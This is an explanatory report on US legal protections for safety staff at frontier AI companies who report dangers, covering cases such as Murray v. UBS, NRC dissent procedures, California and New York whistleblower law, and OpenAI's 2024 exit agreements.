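In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. It held that a whistleblower must prove that his report contributed to the dismissal, but not that his employer was hostile towards him. A manager who likes an employee can still break the law by firing him because his reports have become inconvenient. The employer's defence depends on whether it would have done the same to an otherwise identical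 employee who had reported nothing.

Murray lost his verdict again in February 2025, when the Second Circuit ruled two to one in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) that the trial judge's definition of a contributing factor was too broad. The judge had told the jury that it meant one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The majority held that a report must actually help cause the dismissal, and ordered further proceedings. It gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. The report has affected how the company carried out the firing, but it may not have been a reason for it.

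The majority's concern about the wording is reasonable, because if almost any effect counts, an employer could fail the first part of the test merely by being careful. But Murray had cited decisions from ten other federal appeals courts that use the broader description of a contributing factor. The majority replied that none of those courts had considered whether the phrase was suitable for a jury.

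The Supreme Court declined to hear Murray's second appeal in November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*). The trial judge ordered a retrial in February 2026, and the parties reached a settlement in principle the next month (Jarvis, 2026, *UBS Whistleblower Suit Ends In Settlement After Retrial Order*), fourteen years after UBS dismissed Murray.

The 2024 ruling on intent still applies nationwide. The Second Circuit's narrower definition of a contributing factor binds federal trial courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Ruth works in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, where judges have used the broader wording in a case under a railway safety law with the same test. The difference might matter in Daniel's case if his manager's note had said only, "Clear breach of policy. Check with legal first, because he has complained about the valves." A jury that followed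 the broader wording literally could find that his complaint was a contributing factor, but under the narrower definition he would need better evidence.

### Procedures for disagreeing

A lawsuit like Murray's can compensate someone for losing his job, but it can't settle a technical disagreement while there is still time to act on it. The NRC has a procedure for handling such disagreements, called a differing professional opinion. A staff member who thinks the agency has made the wrong decision on a technical or policy matter can file a written objection without alleging that anyone broke a rule. The objection goes to a review panel that includes someone from a list the objector proposes. The panel reports to a senior manager, who makes a decision that the objector can appeal to a higher official. Under another procedure, called non-concurrence, NRC staff can decline to endorse a draft decision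 and attach their reasons to it.

Michael Peck used both. He had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, where surveys had found a new earthquake fault. Peck thought the operator had not shown that the plant met the earthquake requirements in its licence. In 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion arguing that the reactors should not run until the operator had shown this. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. He continued to work for the NRC, and the reactors ran throughout.

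The panel may have been right about the earthquakes. Peck's case shows that the procedure can give an objector a reasoned answer without ending his career, but it is only one case. A panel of colleagues may be reluctant to tell senior managers that they were wrong, and some NRC staff have said in surveys that they feared using the procedure would harm their careers.

An AI company could copy the NRC's procedure more easily than an institutional review board's veto, because management would keep the final decision. At a company like OpenAI, Ruth can already take her concern to Compliance. Under the NRC's procedure, she would also get a written answer from people who had not made the original decision, and she could appeal. The company would need to set a deadline, since Ruth has two weeks before the release and Peck waited more than a year. It would also need reviewers who don't stand to gain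 from an early launch, who are easier to find at the NRC because its staff don't own shares in the plants they inspect.

The differing professional opinions procedure is for the NRC's own staff. For workers at nuclear plants, the NRC issued a policy statement in 1996 that calls on employers to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", where people feel free to raise concerns and managers review them promptly, give them proper priority and tell the person what they decided. The statement covers much more than dismissals. For example, an engineer may stop raising concerns if her manager sighs whenever she does, but a court would not award her back pay for that. The statement is not a regulation, so the NRC cannot fine a company simply for falling short of it.

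### Refusing dangerous work

In 1974, a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio fell to his death through a wire screen that hung about 20 feet above the floor. Less than two weeks later, a foreman told two of the dead man's colleagues, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, to work on the same screen. They refused. The foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company put written reprimands in their files.

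In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Department of Labor regulation that protects workers who refuse dangerous tasks. The protection applies only when a worker reasonably believes that the task puts him in real danger of death or serious injury, and when there is too little time to get the hazard fixed through an inspection. If possible, he must first have asked his employer to fix it. The Court noted that the worker can't order the employer to correct the hazard or to clear other people from the area. If a court later decides that he acted unreasonably or in bad faith, the employer may punish him.

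The regulation covers workers who refuse to expose themselves to danger, so it wouldn't help Ruth, who is safe at her desk. The people at risk are strangers whom someone might later attack with a weapon the model helped build. The refusal clause in the nuclear law is closer to what she needs because it doesn't require the worker to be in danger, but it applies only to illegal practices. Neither law covers someone who refuses to work on a lawful project because it endangers other people.

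### Millstone

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut that punishing a company for one case of retaliation may not make other workers feel safe. In 1993 it fined Northeast Utilities, which ran the plant, $100,000 over the harassment of Paul Blanch, an engineer who had raised concerns about faulty instruments. Meanwhile another engineer, George Galatis, had found that the company was moving all the hot fuel from one of the plant's three reactors into a storage pool sooner than its licence allowed. He pressed the matter inside the company for well over a year before he went to the NRC. *Time* put him on its cover in March 1996.

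By the end of that month, all three reactors were shut, and the NRC later decided that none could restart without a vote of its commissioners. NRC staff also examined how the company had treated people who raised concerns. They found that managers did not tolerate dissenting views and that the company had failed over several years to correct this unhealthy working environment.

In October 1996, the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to produce a plan for handling its employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent firm to oversee it. The firm, Little Harbor Consultants, interviewed workers about whether they were willing to speak up and reported its findings to both the NRC and the company. Northeast Utilities could not restart a reactor until it had satisfied the NRC about its handling of employees' concerns and its technical failings. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999,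 and the company permanently closed the third.

This approach catches subtle retaliation that individual lawsuits tend to miss. Nobody had to prove that a particular email contributed to a dismissal, and workers who had never complained could tell the consultants they were afraid to complain. The company also had a much stronger reason to change than it did after a $100,000 fine, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

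However, the NRC acted only after years of complaints and a national magazine cover story. The reactors had also shut because of technical problems and doubts about whether they complied with their licences. Millstone therefore shows that a regulator can make a better working climate a condition of restarting a plant, but it doesn't show that a regulator would close a running plant because its staff were frightened.

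The NRC could impose that condition because nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without its licence. No American agency licenses frontier AI models. An official who learned that half the safety testers at Ruth's company were afraid to report bad results could publicise the problem or look for a law the company had broken, but could not make the company delay its next model until the testers felt able to speak.

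## What does general US employment law give AI staff?

Unlike nuclear and aviation workers, safety testers at AI companies have no whistleblower law for their industry, so they have to rely on laws for employees in general. Most of those laws protect only people who report that someone has broken the law. New York's whistleblower law and two federal statutes on government contractors also protect people who report serious danger.

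### California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code matters most, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. The legislature passed it in 1984 to protect staff who reported crimes to the government, and later extended it to internal reports. As amended by the California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), the section bars employers from retaliating against an employee for telling a government agency, her manager or a colleague with authority to investigate about something she has reasonable cause to believe breaks a law or regulation. Employers also may not retaliate because they suspect she is about to make such a report.

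The section applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so the employer of Ruth, the invented safety tester, could not defend itself by arguing that she was only doing her job when she disclosed the information.

It also wouldn't matter that her managers had already seen the test result. In 2014, an Orange County nightclub owner fired a bartender who complained that she had not been paid for three shifts, and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. An appeal court held that she had not "disclosed" anything, because the owner already knew about the unpaid wages. The California Supreme Court rejected that reading in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023).

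But Ruth must report a suspected breach of law. She doesn't have to name the law, and she can be wrong about it if her belief was reasonable. California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (Judicial Council of California, 2024), excludes reports about policies that an employee considers "merely unwise". If she emails her manager, "This model is too dangerous to release," the statute probably doesn't protect her, because she has criticised the company's judgement. Her claim is much stronger if she writes, "We told customers that the model gives no useful help with weapons, and that's false," because she has described what may be illegal deception of consumers, even though the danger to the public is the same.

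Refusing to take part in an activity is riskier than reporting it. The law protects a report if the employee reasonably believes the activity is illegal, but it protects a refusal only if a judge finds that the activity really would have broken the law. If Ruth reasonably but wrongly thinks a release is illegal, the company can't legally punish her for saying so, but it can punish her for refusing to work on it.

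Small acts of retaliation may not count either. The Judicial Council cites a ruling that the employer's action must materially affect the terms or conditions of the job. Dismissal meets that test, but leaving Ruth out of launch meetings might not, unless it harms her prospects at the company.

A dismissed employee can also sue for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing about AI whistleblowers, suggests that someone fired for disclosing a serious risk might win such a claim. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025) gives the example of a worker fired for refusing to fix prices. California courts require the policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the state's supreme court allowed a claim by an inspector who had complained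 that his employer was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection. He could rely on federal aviation safety regulations, but an AI company employee would struggle to find a comparable rule for AI models.

### Proving why the company acted

If Ruth's report qualifies under section 1102.5, the contributing-factor test in section 1102.6 applies to her claim. Some California courts overlooked this test for years, including in Wallen Lawson's suit against the paint manufacturer PPG.

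Lawson looked after PPG's products in Lowe's home improvement stores. He said his supervisor told him in 2017 to tint slow-selling paint to shades customers had not ordered. Lowe's would then have to sell it at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to PPG's ethics hotline and refused to take part. PPG eventually stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of him. Lawson had also been missing his sales targets, and PPG fired him some months later for failing to improve.

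A federal judge rejected Lawson's whistleblower claim against PPG because he had not shown that the company's complaints about his performance were a pretext. The judge used a test from discrimination law that looks for a single true reason for a dismissal. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that whistleblowers don't have to pass that test. Lawson could win even if his poor sales were a genuine reason for firing him, unless PPG had clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. The court did not decide whether PPG had such evidence.

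The opinion accepts that a California employee must prove retaliatory intent. The US Supreme Court later held in *Murray v. UBS* that Sarbanes-Oxley does not require such proof. It is unclear how much the California requirement adds, because the California court described the employee's burden as showing that her whistleblowing was a contributing factor.

California's SB 497, in force since January 2024, creates a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of her protected activity. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which also covers conduct that section 1102.5 protects. The employer can rebut it with evidence of another reason. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protected employee conduct* (2023), an analysis of an early version of the bill, gives the example of a worker caught stealing the day after she exercises her rights.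 The presumption would apply to her, but evidence of the theft would easily defeat it.

The bill's author said that just over 90% of retaliation claims filed with the state's Labor Commissioner were dismissed, largely because workers couldn't get evidence held by their employers. The figure covers all kinds of retaliation claims, and some were probably weak. The California Chamber of Commerce and other employer groups objected that courts already considered timing, and that a firing within 90 days proves little if the employee was promoted in between.

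The committee expected that an employer could rebut the presumption by giving a legitimate reason, and the employee would then again have to show that the reason was a pretext. Section 1102.6 sets a much stricter standard for employers, so the presumption probably helps a whistleblower most with the first step of her case, when she has no email connecting her report to her dismissal. For example, Ruth can use the presumption if she reports a violation on 1 March and the company fires her on 1 May, but not if it waits until July.

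### New York

New York's law was once narrower than California's. The old text, in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, protected employees only if they reported healthcare fraud or a violation of law that endangered public health or safety. Since an amendment took effect in 2022, employees need only reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to the public. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, also covers former employees, most individual contractors, and reports that employees make as part of their job.

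The same standard applies to an employee who objects to the conduct or refuses to take part. If Ruth worked in New York, she might therefore be able to refuse to sign the test report for a lawful release. Refusing would be much riskier in California.

Before going to a public body, which in New York includes a member of Congress, Ruth would have to try to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She could skip this step if the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that the supervisor already knew and would not act. Her managers have seen the result and decided to go ahead, so she would have a good argument for skipping it.

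Ruth's case would depend mainly on whether the danger was "substantial and specific". *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) discusses the same phrase in a federal bill and concludes that it would probably exclude fears of highly speculative future harms. Ruth has a test result, which is more specific than a general fear about AI. The company would reply that nobody is in danger unless a stranger gets past the safeguards, obtains the materials and carries out an attack. It is uncertain which argument a New York court would accept.

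Ruth would have two years to sue and could ask for a jury. She could win reinstatement, lost pay and, if the company acted wilfully, punitive damages. However, section 740 lacks California's clear-and-convincing standard and 90-day presumption. A judge may also order an employee to pay the company's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Anthropic's staff gained the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act when the company went public. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had gone public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has been listed for years, as have Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI was still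 private in early October 2026.

An employee whom Anthropic dismissed several months before its stock market listing probably can't use section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Courts have also generally refused to apply the section to people who work abroad, which leaves out Google DeepMind's staff in London.

Two whistleblower lawyers write in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the act may protect AI staff whose reports involve securities fraud, shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules. Suppose Ruth's company is listed and has told investors that it never releases a model that fails a certain safety test. Its new model has failed, and the company plans to release it without telling them. If Ruth tells her manager that the company is misleading its shareholders, section 806 probably protects her. If the company has instead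 warned investors that criminals might use its models to build weapons, she may have no fraud to report, even though she is worried about the people a weapon might kill, because her case under this law depends on what the company told its shareholders.

OpenAI's staff might have a claim through the company's work for listed companies. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of private contractors to listed companies. The case concerned firms that ran mutual funds, and some lower courts have since required a connection between the fraud and the contractor's work for the listed company. An OpenAI employee might therefore be protected for reporting fraud connected with the company's work for Microsoft, but probably not for reporting a problem unrelated to that work.

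The Dodd-Frank Act is more useful to an employee of a private company, because a company can defraud its investors before it lists its shares. But because of *Digital Realty v. Somers*, she must go to the SEC before the company retaliates. (An SEC rule, 21F-17, also forbids companies to impede such reports, including through confidentiality agreements.)

### Companies with federal contracts

The federal statute 41 USC 4712 protects whistleblowers employed by most federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients, and 10 USC 4701 protects those employed by Department of Defense and NASA contractors. Both cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so they fit Ruth's situation better than any other existing federal law.

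She would have to tell the right person. The statutes list members of Congress, inspectors general, officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, and company employees responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct. A compliance officer should therefore count, but a manager who only assigns her work might not. If the company retaliated, she would complain to the agency's inspector general, normally within three years. She could go to federal court if the agency rejected her complaint or took too long. The contributing-factor test would apply, and she could get her job back.

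These laws could apply to several frontier developers. In summer 2025, the Department of Defense announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. But OpenAI's was a prototype agreement, a type exempt from many procurement rules, and the department made it with a subsidiary that serves the public sector. A company in that position could argue that it has no "contract" in the statutory sense, or that Ruth works for a different company in the group.

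It could also argue that the danger has nothing to do with the government's work. The wording of 41 USC 4712 requires mismanagement and abuse of authority to relate to a federal contract or grant, but does not clearly require this of dangers to the public. That favours Ruth if the model she tested is a consumer product, though a judge might be reluctant to extend the law to all of a company's products because of one small contract. The statutes also exclude many disclosures about work for intelligence agencies, where problems would be especially hard for outsiders to discover.

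### Acting together

Ruth may have more protection if she acts with colleagues, depending on what they ask for. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. It excludes supervisors, so a senior researcher who manages a team may not qualify.

The act probably protects Ruth and four other testers if they protest that the company gives them too little time to do their work, but it may not if they protest that the model endangers the public. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, held that it didn't protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The Board reasoned that the nurses had acted out of concern for the residents, not over their own working conditions.

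Employees can also lose their protection by publicly criticising their company's product. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a dispute with their station, had distributed handbills attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. An open letter from AI staff that only called a model dangerous would carry a similar risk. The 2024 "right to warn" letter had a better claim to protection because its signatories wanted their employers to stop retaliating against staff, and freedom from retaliation is a working condition.

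### Trade secrets

Ruth can still get into trouble over a protected report if she hands over confidential material. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone who discloses confidential trade secrets. Her company could therefore say it fired her for giving away its testing methods, not for reporting a crime.

Under 18 USC 1833(b), an employee who discloses a trade secret in a confidential report of a suspected violation is immune from lawsuits and prosecution under federal or state trade-secret law. If she sues over retaliation for the report, she can also give the secret to her lawyer and file it in court under seal. But the immunity does not stop the company from firing her, and it does not expressly cover a claim that she breached a confidentiality agreement.

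An employee may also have to spend money to prove immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He argued that he was immune, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether he was.

### A dangerous release that breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold, both lawyers, describe a case in which a company's testers find that a new model can, with some jailbreaking, carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. The company releases the model with weak safeguards and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee reports the results in confidence to the government. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain that the company has broken any law, and doubt that the employee would have any recourse if the company fired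 her.

The company's false statements give her the best chance of legal protection. If it had released the same model but described the results honestly, she would have lost most of her possible claims.

| Law | If the company misrepresents the results | If it describes them honestly |
|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Probably protects her report, if she reasonably believes the statements are illegal | No protection unless the release breaks some other law |
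| New York section 740 | Probably protects her report | Protects her report if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | May protect her if the company is listed and the statements could deceive investors | Probably no protection |
| Dodd-Frank | May protect her if she told the SEC that investors were deceived | Probably no protection |
| Federal contractor statutes | May protect her if the company has a qualifying contract | The same, if the danger is substantial and specific |
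| Trade-secret immunity | Covers a confidential report of the suspected violation | Does not apply without a suspected violation |

An honest but reckless company may therefore have more freedom to fire her than a dishonest one. That makes sense if whistleblower law is meant to enforce other laws, but it leaves a gap if the law is meant to warn the government about dangers legislators have not yet addressed.

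A tester in San Francisco would also need to judge, before she reports, whether her employer had misled anyone, whether it held the right kind of federal contract, and which officials she could safely tell. If she sends the results to a journalist or an outside evaluator instead, section 1102.5 does not protect her even if the company has committed a crime, because neither is on its list of recipients. Since January 2026, section 1102.5 has also protected any employee in California who reasonably believes that she is reporting a breach of SB 53 to the right person.

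## How do contracts, equity and visas keep AI staff quiet?

An employee at an AI company may have a legal right to report a danger and still keep quiet. This may be because she has promised never to criticise the company, has most of her savings in shares she can't freely sell, or could have to leave the country if she loses her job. OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in May 2024, show how strong this pressure can be.

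### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity (a stake in the company), which vests, or becomes theirs, in stages. Staff tend to think of vested equity as pay they have already earned.

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or they could lose all their vested equity. They could also lose it if they signed and later broke the agreement, and merely admitting that the agreement existed would break it.

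Piper published more of the paperwork five days later. Leavers had 60 days to sign a general release, which gives up legal claims against the company, or lose their vested equity. In two cases the documents expired after seven days, and when one employee asked for another week to review them, OpenAI refused. Most people signed. OpenAI warned one person who refused and found a lawyer that he could not take part in future "tender offers", the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares, so he might not be able to sell his equity for years.

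The documents that set up OpenAI's equity scheme also let the company cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". A safety researcher fired for raising a concern could have lost years of earned pay, even if they had broken no promise to the company.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But he had signed the equity documents in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He had signed a termination letter that contained the threat. Executives sign many documents without reading every clause, so the signatures don't prove that either man knew. Staff still had to take the threat seriously, because they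 could not know whether OpenAI would carry it out.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would develop AI responsibly. He told OpenAI that he would not sign because he thought the policy was unethical. The equity he risked was worth about $2 million, according to Time, and he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

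His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI publicly, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from publishing internal documents to back up a claim that the company was reckless.

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo should therefore have kept his. The company also released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the former employee. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI would also stop enforcing promises not to recruit its staff.

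Piper later wrote that she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not been released, except people with mutual agreements. OpenAI told some people that it was releasing them, but told others only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker because a company can change its intentions. One former employee realised that he could now criticise OpenAI but might still be forbidden to mention that he had ever promised not to. He kept quiet about his release until the company gave him permission.

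Piper also wanted OpenAI to promise never to exclude critics from share sales. The company replied that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

### The complaint to the SEC

In a letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally stopped staff from speaking to regulators. They had already filed a formal complaint, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reports their allegations that the agreements barred employees from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them give up any whistleblower award. Their lawyers argued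 that the agreements might also breach the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the federal law that gives whistleblowers immunity over trade secrets, according to Whistleblower Network News.

The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17, which since 2011 has forbidden anyone to impede reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. A company breaks the rule if it enforces, or threatens to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report.

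The SEC doesn't have to show that a contract silenced anybody. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that threatened staff with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of nobody the form had stopped from reporting. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI therefore could not defend itself by saying that its shares were not publicly traded.

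However, the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would not help Ruth, the invented safety tester, if she wanted to tell another agency that a model could help someone build a weapon.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was concerned the agreements might be stopping employees from making protected disclosures to regulators. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. It usually investigates in private and can drop a case without announcing it, so the public can't tell whether it found a violation. OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns.

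### The "right to warn" letter

The open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was partly a response to agreements like OpenAI's. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo and their eleven co-signatories made four demands of AI companies:

1. Don't use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics through their vested equity.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
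3. Let current and former staff discuss risks with the public and with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Seven people signed by name. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one who still worked at one of the companies, and he said he had no particular warning about his employer. The four current OpenAI employees who signed all did so anonymously. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

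In reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, but The Decoder pointed out that Altman was a member of that committee at the time. Google declined to comment.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protection in principle but objected to the fourth demand. He thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it necessary, which could be dangerous. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. This is a serious objection, because safety testers excluded from meetings will find fewer problems. But the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. Achiam preferred a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material. Under that rule, Ruth could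 say publicly that she was worried about a model but not what it had done in her test.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, though it did not threaten people's vested equity. In summer 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, which offer departing staff extra pay, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June. He also said it would not enforce existing agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns.

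McCandlish also wrote that people were free to reveal that they had signed, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. A former employee responded that his had been clear, because it explicitly forbade him to mention the agreement. McCandlish replied that Anthropic was not denying it had offered confidential agreements, and that everyone could now disclose them. Anthropic would still honour its other obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

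An employee who refuses a severance agreement normally loses only extra pay, perhaps a few months' salary. Under OpenAI's exit terms, she could have lost pay she had earned over several years. Anthropic's severance agreements therefore put less pressure on people to sign, but they could still keep criticism from the public. A secret agreement also hides why someone is silent.

### Which contract terms are void?

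The law already overrides many contracts that would stop someone from reporting a crime. Besides the SEC's rule, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employer policies that prevent staff from reporting suspected violations of law to the government. Since 2022, California has also required non-disparagement clauses in separation agreements to let the employee discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. The employer must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. A seven-day deadline like OpenAI's would usually meet that minimum. SB 53 and several newer bills restrict contracts that waive AI whistleblowers' rights.

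These rules don't cancel confidentiality agreements altogether. If Ruth gives a journalist the results of her tests on a dangerous but lawful model, her company can probably still sue her for breach of contract.

A clause can deter people even if no court would enforce it. An employee with a week to decide may not find a lawyer in time, and a lawyer may only be able to tell her that she would probably win. One former OpenAI employee, who later did work involving the evaluator METR, signed the exit agreement and eventually learned that it was probably unenforceable. This person thought it had some effect anyway, because AI companies need to trust an evaluator with secrets and this person wanted a reputation for keeping promises. But the same person considered ordinary confidentiality agreements and informal pressure bigger obstacles to criticism. For example, a company might become less willing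 to collaborate or make life harder for a critic's friends on its staff.

### Unvested equity and share sales

An employee normally loses her unvested equity when she leaves, so a company doesn't need an unusual contract to put it at risk. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a company could lawfully keep the restricted shares of a broker who resigned before they vested, even though he had chosen to take part of his pay in those shares.

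Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he was worried about the dangers of AI. He had worked there for four months, and his equity would have started to vest after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told the reporter that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. However, he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. OpenAI had dropped a vesting restriction on new staff in December 2025, though it did so to compete for talent, Fortune (2025) reported.

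The threat of losing equity is stronger when the company chooses the date of a dismissal, because it can fire someone just before their equity vests. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and he says almost $1 million of his equity was about to vest. He says the company offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, and that he refused.

Vested shares in a private company can also be difficult to sell. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, said he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the company's stock market listing and the waiting period that follows it. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him calling the shares a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Ho was not a whistleblower, but he publicly warned that frontier AI companies were overvalued, which could have reduced the value of his own shares. His case shows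 that a financial interest doesn't silence everyone, but an employee who wants to warn the public about a model still has to consider that she may lose money by doing so, even if the company doesn't punish her.

### What a dismissed engineer loses

Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. These figures are only a rough guide, because people who choose to report their pay may not be typical.

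Suppose Elena, an invented engineer, earns $557,000 at a frontier developer, half of it in equity. When she joined, the company granted her four years' worth of equity, which vests evenly. The company fires her after two years because she reported a danger. If the share price has not changed, she loses:

| What Elena has | Value | After her dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | About $23,000 a month | Stops |
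| Unvested equity | $557,000 | She loses it |
| Vested equity | $557,000 | She keeps it, but may have to wait to sell |

Under OpenAI's old exit terms, she could have lost the vested equity as well, for a total of more than $1.1 million.

Her real loss depends on her next job. If she finds one with the same pay after three months, she has lost about $140,000 in salary and equity. But if her old company's share price has tripled since she joined, her unvested equity was worth about $1.7 million, which a new employer may not match. The industry is small, so she may also find it hard to get another job if companies see her as a troublemaker.

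Elena might recover the lost equity if she wins a retaliation case. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably allow this, but they want legislators to make it explicit, because existing whistleblower statutes do not.

### Private arbitration

If Elena's employment contract has an arbitration clause, as many in the United States do, an arbitrator will probably decide her claim instead of a jury. The hearing is usually private, and a court can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds. If she wins, her colleagues may never learn that she did, or that the company fired her for reporting a danger.

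California passed a law to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court blocked it in 2023. So a claim under section 1102.5 will usually go to arbitration if the employee has agreed to it. Claims under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act are exempt, but federal appeals courts have sent retaliation claims under the Dodd-Frank Act to arbitration. If Elena reported the same fraud to her manager and the SEC, she could end up with one case in court and another before an arbitrator.

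### Work visas

Elena is Spanish and works in the United States on an H-1B visa, which allows an employer to hire a foreign specialist. If she loses her job, she usually has up to 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her, change her immigration status or leave the country. Losing her job may also disrupt an application for permanent residence that her employer is sponsoring.

Her legal claim will take much longer than 60 days, since she must wait 180 days before she can take a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint to federal court. She could continue the case from Spain, but meeting her lawyer and gathering evidence would be harder, and she would have to pay for the case without an American salary.

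Ganz and Koch propose giving whistleblowers in this position temporary permission to stay if there is reasonable cause to believe that the wrongdoing they reported occurred. Without such a rule, Elena could win her job back two years later and still be unable to return to work until the company that fired her filed new immigration paperwork.

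## What do US laws and bills written for AI protect?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some AI staff who warn of a catastrophic danger, even if their employer has broken no law. Illinois has copied most of these protections, while New York's AI law has none. A federal bill would cover far more people and give them stronger remedies, but it was pending in early November 2026.

### Who is a "covered employee"?

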